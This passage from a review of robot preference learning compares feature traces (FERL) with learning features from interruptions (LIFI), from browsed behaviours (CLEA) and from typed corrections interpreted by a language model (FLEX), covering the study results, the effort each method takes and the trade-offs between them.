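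For abstract preferences such as comfort, it is hard to know where a trace should begin. A person might get around this by breaking comfort down into simpler features, such as the arm's distance from her face and whether it approaches from behind. But she would have to identify those features herself, and the reward would still lack any she missed. Bobu and colleagues suggest combining traces with other kinds of input for abstract preferences, but they have not tested this.

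FERL's definition of a feature excludes speed. The network's input includes the positions of the arm and objects but not their speeds, so the feature has the same value whether the hand passes the laptop at 5 cm per second or 50. Adding speed to the state would not fully solve this. Suppose a person wants to teach the robot to slow down near the laptop. If she starts the hand at 50 cm per second and slows it steadily to a stop over two seconds, it travels 50 cm and leaves the area she is trying to teach. Its speed and its distance from the laptop then change together, which creates another misleading correlation.

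One possible solution, suggested by environment edits, is for the robot to replay one path while the person changes only its speed, but nobody appears to have tried it. Bobu and colleagues propose extending PCB to learn an acceptable speed from an object's positions at two successive moments, but this is also untested. Other features that depend on actions or the order of events present the same difficulty, because a single state doesn't record what the robot is doing or has already done.

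Unsafe states are the limit with the best-tested remedy, which is to record traces on a virtual robot. Ngui and colleagues (2024) found that traces of a virtual arm taught three features about as well as traces of a real one. The virtual arm also allowed movements that the real one didn't. The physical UR5e could sense pushes only at its hand, so a person could not guide its elbow directly, for example to teach it to keep the elbow away from a vase. However, all three features concerned the position of the hand, and none involved the heavy loads or sharp tools that the researchers give as reasons for using a virtual robot.

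## What other kinds of human input can supply a missing feature?

Feature traces suit people who can show where a preference matters and where it stops mattering. People who only know that the robot did something wrong, or who could explain the problem in one sentence, must first translate that into movements. FERRET lets them move objects instead of the robot, but they still have to act out the feature. The targeted demonstrations that Merker and colleagues request can't supply a missing feature, because the robot must already have the feature being demonstrated. Three newer methods get features from interruptions, browsing and typed sentences.

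### Stopping the robot

*Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2025) presents LIFI, a method in which the person only has to intervene when the robot makes a mistake. The robot then learns a feature that explains the failure and uses it to change its behaviour.

*Towards Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Moorman et al., 2024) describes a design in which a person intervenes by pressing a button. The press indicates only when something went wrong, whereas a push in FERL also has a direction. A network trained on other people's interventions therefore has to supply the explanation. Participants watch a Spot robot attempt four chores, such as sweeping up plastic "broken glass" or cutting play dough with a real knife. When they stop it, they pick the reason from a list and demonstrate the correct movement.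 The network learns to predict the reason from the time of the interruption and the movements of the robot and the objects.

The researchers drew up the list from a pilot study with 13 people, whose reasons came down to an object's orientation, its position relative to other objects, and the robot's speed. The network therefore outputs a category instead of a number for each state. If someone stops the robot because the knife is pointing at her, the output should be "orientation". A second network, which imitates the demonstrations, takes this category as an extra input when it chooses the robot's next action. The robot never learns a reward, but it tells the person which feature it inferred, so she has a chance to notice a wrong guess (Botti, 2024, *Improving Learning from Demonstration in Real-World Scenarios*).

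Hedlund-Botti and colleagues expected the timing of an interruption to be informative, since a person who stops the robot 20 cm from an obstacle shows roughly what distance she considers safe. But many people in the pilot waited until the failure was irreversible, such as when all the glass was already on the floor. The researchers planned to add a button for warnings. Their network also assumes that everyone who interrupts in the same situation has the same reason. If one person objects to the angle of the knife and another to its speed, and both press at the same moment, the network assigns both interruptions the same explanation.

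In the 2025 study, 48 participants evaluated the robot on household tasks. Adding features improved the robot's performance and people's ratings of workload, usability and trust, compared with a version that had no features. An inferred feature is therefore better than none, but the study didn't test whether an interruption can replace a trace.

### Browsing through behaviours

In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) present CLEA, a method that uses the choices people already make about which behaviours to try out when customising a robot.

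Twenty-five people designed signals for Kuri, a small home robot that helped them find objects in a room. Each signal, such as the one for "searching", combined a video on the robot's screen, a sound and a head movement. Participants could scroll through up to 100 options at a time, from a library of 8,184, and run any that looked interesting on the real robot. CLEA treats the options they ran as explored and the others as ignored.

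A neural network then learns to describe each behaviour with a list of numbers, so that two explored behaviours are closer to each other than to an ignored one. Suppose a participant sees videos A, B, C and D, and runs B and D. One of the resulting training terms is

loss = max(0, distance from B to D − distance from B to A + margin)

where the distances are squared. If they are 0.5 and 0.4 and the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.2. Training moves the videos' descriptions until A is farther from B than D is, by at least the margin. The network also learns from the reverse case, with two ignored behaviours and one explored one.

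The result is a list of up to 128 unnamed numbers. Each list describes a whole behaviour, so it can help rank finished behaviours, but it doesn't give a motion planner the cost of having the hand at a particular point.

To test the features, Dennler and colleagues had 42 other people rank sets of five behaviours. They trained a reward network for each person on 70% of the rankings and tested it on the rest. The best features for videos and sounds came from combining CLEA with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a behaviour and reconstruct it. The resulting rewards predicted 97% of choices between videos and 95% between sounds.

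For head movements, the same combination reached 98%, but features from an untrained network did about as well. Learning the reward directly from the raw movements gave only 57%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a fixed, compact description of the movements, regardless of what people had explored.

People's exploration mattered more when the reward was a simple weighted sum. The researchers ran 15 such tests, covering three types of behaviour and five lengths of description. Features trained with CLEA did best in 13 of them, but in 12 of those CLEA was combined with some form of autoencoder.

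Dennler and colleagues class FERL's lessons as "proxy tasks", which people must complete before they can customise the robot. They argue that people may lack the motivation for these, whereas exploring is part of what they came to do. Their experiments don't measure motivation, though, and they acknowledge that people who already know a robot well may explore less. CLEA also needs a large library of behaviours that all complete the task. To learn about the laptop, it would need paths both over and around it, and enough people who looked at one kind and skipped the other.

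### Typing a correction

FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, uses language to define features and demonstrations to set their weights. The person watches the robot's current path and types a correction, such as "Don't spill on my laptop." The language model GPT-4o first checks whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes Python code to compute it. It then infers the purpose behind the correction, broadens features to match (from laptops to electronics, for example), and removes those that no longer matter.

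Because the feature is a piece of code, it gives a value for every state, including states nobody has visited. But the person doesn't determine its shape. The instructions to GPT-4o include a sample function of the form max(0, 0.4 − d), where d is the horizontal distance to an object in metres. This is FERL's laptop formula with a wider radius. If GPT-4o copies the sample, the feature has a radius of 40 cm whatever the person had in mind. The person can't easily fix this by typing "stay even further away", because FLEX uses corrections only to decide which features matter.

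The sample function also averages over all matching objects. With the hand directly above the laptop, the feature's value is 0.4 if the laptop is the only electronic device. If there is also a phone at the far end of the table, the value drops to 0.2. The robot would then need twice the weight on this feature to be as careful as before.

In seven grid-world scenarios that needed different edits, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible path. In separate tests of the individual steps, GPT-4o made mistakes in 8.6% of trials when adding features, 5.7% when broadening them and 3.8% when removing them. If these mistakes were independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

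A longer simulation tested five corrections in a row. In the fourth scene, a phone overlapped with the laptop, so a robot that avoided the laptop also protected the phone, even though it had no feature for phones. The missing feature became apparent only when the laptop was gone. The same kind of coincidence can make FERL's confidence test fail. FLEX doesn't detect it either, and relies on the person to notice the problem later and type another correction.

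FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and continued to do well in all five scenes. It was compared with other methods, including ALGAE. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced ALGAE to find and define missing features from a few demonstrations, without further human input. ALGAE can only add features, and its performance fell as irrelevant ones accumulated.

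Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then typed their own corrections for a simulated arm. They rated FLEX above ALGAE for task performance, for understanding what they wanted and for avoiding unintended changes. Compared with a method that starts with a long list of features and removes the irrelevant ones, FLEX was significantly better only at understanding what they wanted. It was not significantly easier to use than either method. The researchers later combined these corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended rewards. No participant provided both the corrections and the demonstrations.

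### The four methods compared

None of these studies tested its method against feature traces. The comparisons in the table are inferences from how the methods work, and the LIFI column follows the 2024 design.

| | Traces (FERL) | Interruptions (LIFI) | Browsing (CLEA) | Typed corrections (FLEX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | pushes the robot, then guides it about ten times per feature | presses a button | tries out behaviours, then ranks some | types a sentence and gives demonstrations |
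| Does she have to name the feature? | no, but she must know what she means | no | no | yes, at least roughly |
| Does she have to know where it is high and low? | yes | no, only when to stop the robot | no | no |
| What the robot gets | a graded function of the state | a category | numbers that describe a whole behaviour | code that can compute a graded function of the state |
| What has to exist beforehand | positions of the robot and objects | a network trained on other people's interruptions | a library of behaviours and data from earlier users | a large language model, plus a list of objects and their properties |

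CLEA doesn't need a pretrained model. Dennler and colleagues used features from large pretrained video and audio models as a baseline, and these generally did worse than features trained on what people had explored.

### How much work each method takes

The four methods differ in who does the work. With FERL, the person who wants the feature does all the teaching, while with LIFI and CLEA, earlier users do most of it. Hedlund-Botti and colleagues planned to collect training data from 40 people, each of whom would see 16 failures. If everyone stopped the robot at every failure, there would be 640 interruptions, each with a label and a demonstration. After training, a new user only has to press a button.

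Dennler and colleagues found that participants took an average of 9 seconds to try out a behaviour and 27 seconds to choose a favourite from three options. But each participant tried out about 73 behaviours, so they spent 11 minutes exploring and only 7 answering questions. The 25 participants explored for about four and a half hours in total. That would be a lot of work for one household, but it may be reasonable for a manufacturer that can use the resulting features in every robot it sells.

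Bobu and colleagues did not time their traces, so these figures can't be compared with FERL. Typing a sentence is surely quicker than giving ten traces, but FLEX also needs demonstrations to set the weights, while FERL can reuse the push that started the feature learning.

### When showing is better than telling

Traces should help most clearly with spatial preferences that are easy to show but hard to describe. Suppose someone wants the arm to stay 90 cm away in front of her but only 30 cm away at her sides. She could type "give me more room in front", but the language model would have to fill in both distances and how the boundary changes between them. LIFI would at best identify position as the problem. With traces, she shows the boundary in each direction by ending a trace there. The 12 novices in FERL's user study taught a zone of this kind, though nobody has asked people to teach the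 same zone with the other methods.

The advantage concerns the feature's values at its two ends more than how it changes between them. Traces leave the slope in between partly open, whereas code specifies it exactly, even if the person would have chosen a different one.

Traces are also better suited than FLEX to unusual preferences. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which its designers say fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If someone wants the robot to avoid an empty patch of table where her cat likes to sleep, FLEX has no object to attach the feature to, but she can start her traces above that patch.

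Words are better than traces when the preference covers a whole category, such as all electronics. Traces are also unsuited to preferences about speed, which people in LIFI's pilot study gave as a reason for stopping the robot. There is no position from which to start a trace when the preferences are about sounds or videos, as in CLEA.

LIFI is easier to use than traces because a person can stop the robot without knowing exactly what bothered her. But discomfort is a harder case, because the robot would still have to work out whether orientation, position or speed caused her discomfort, and it could get that wrong.

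A person could also use both words and traces to teach the same feature. A language model could write the first version from her words, and she could then give a few traces to replace the guessed 40 cm with the distance she wants. None of these studies tried this.
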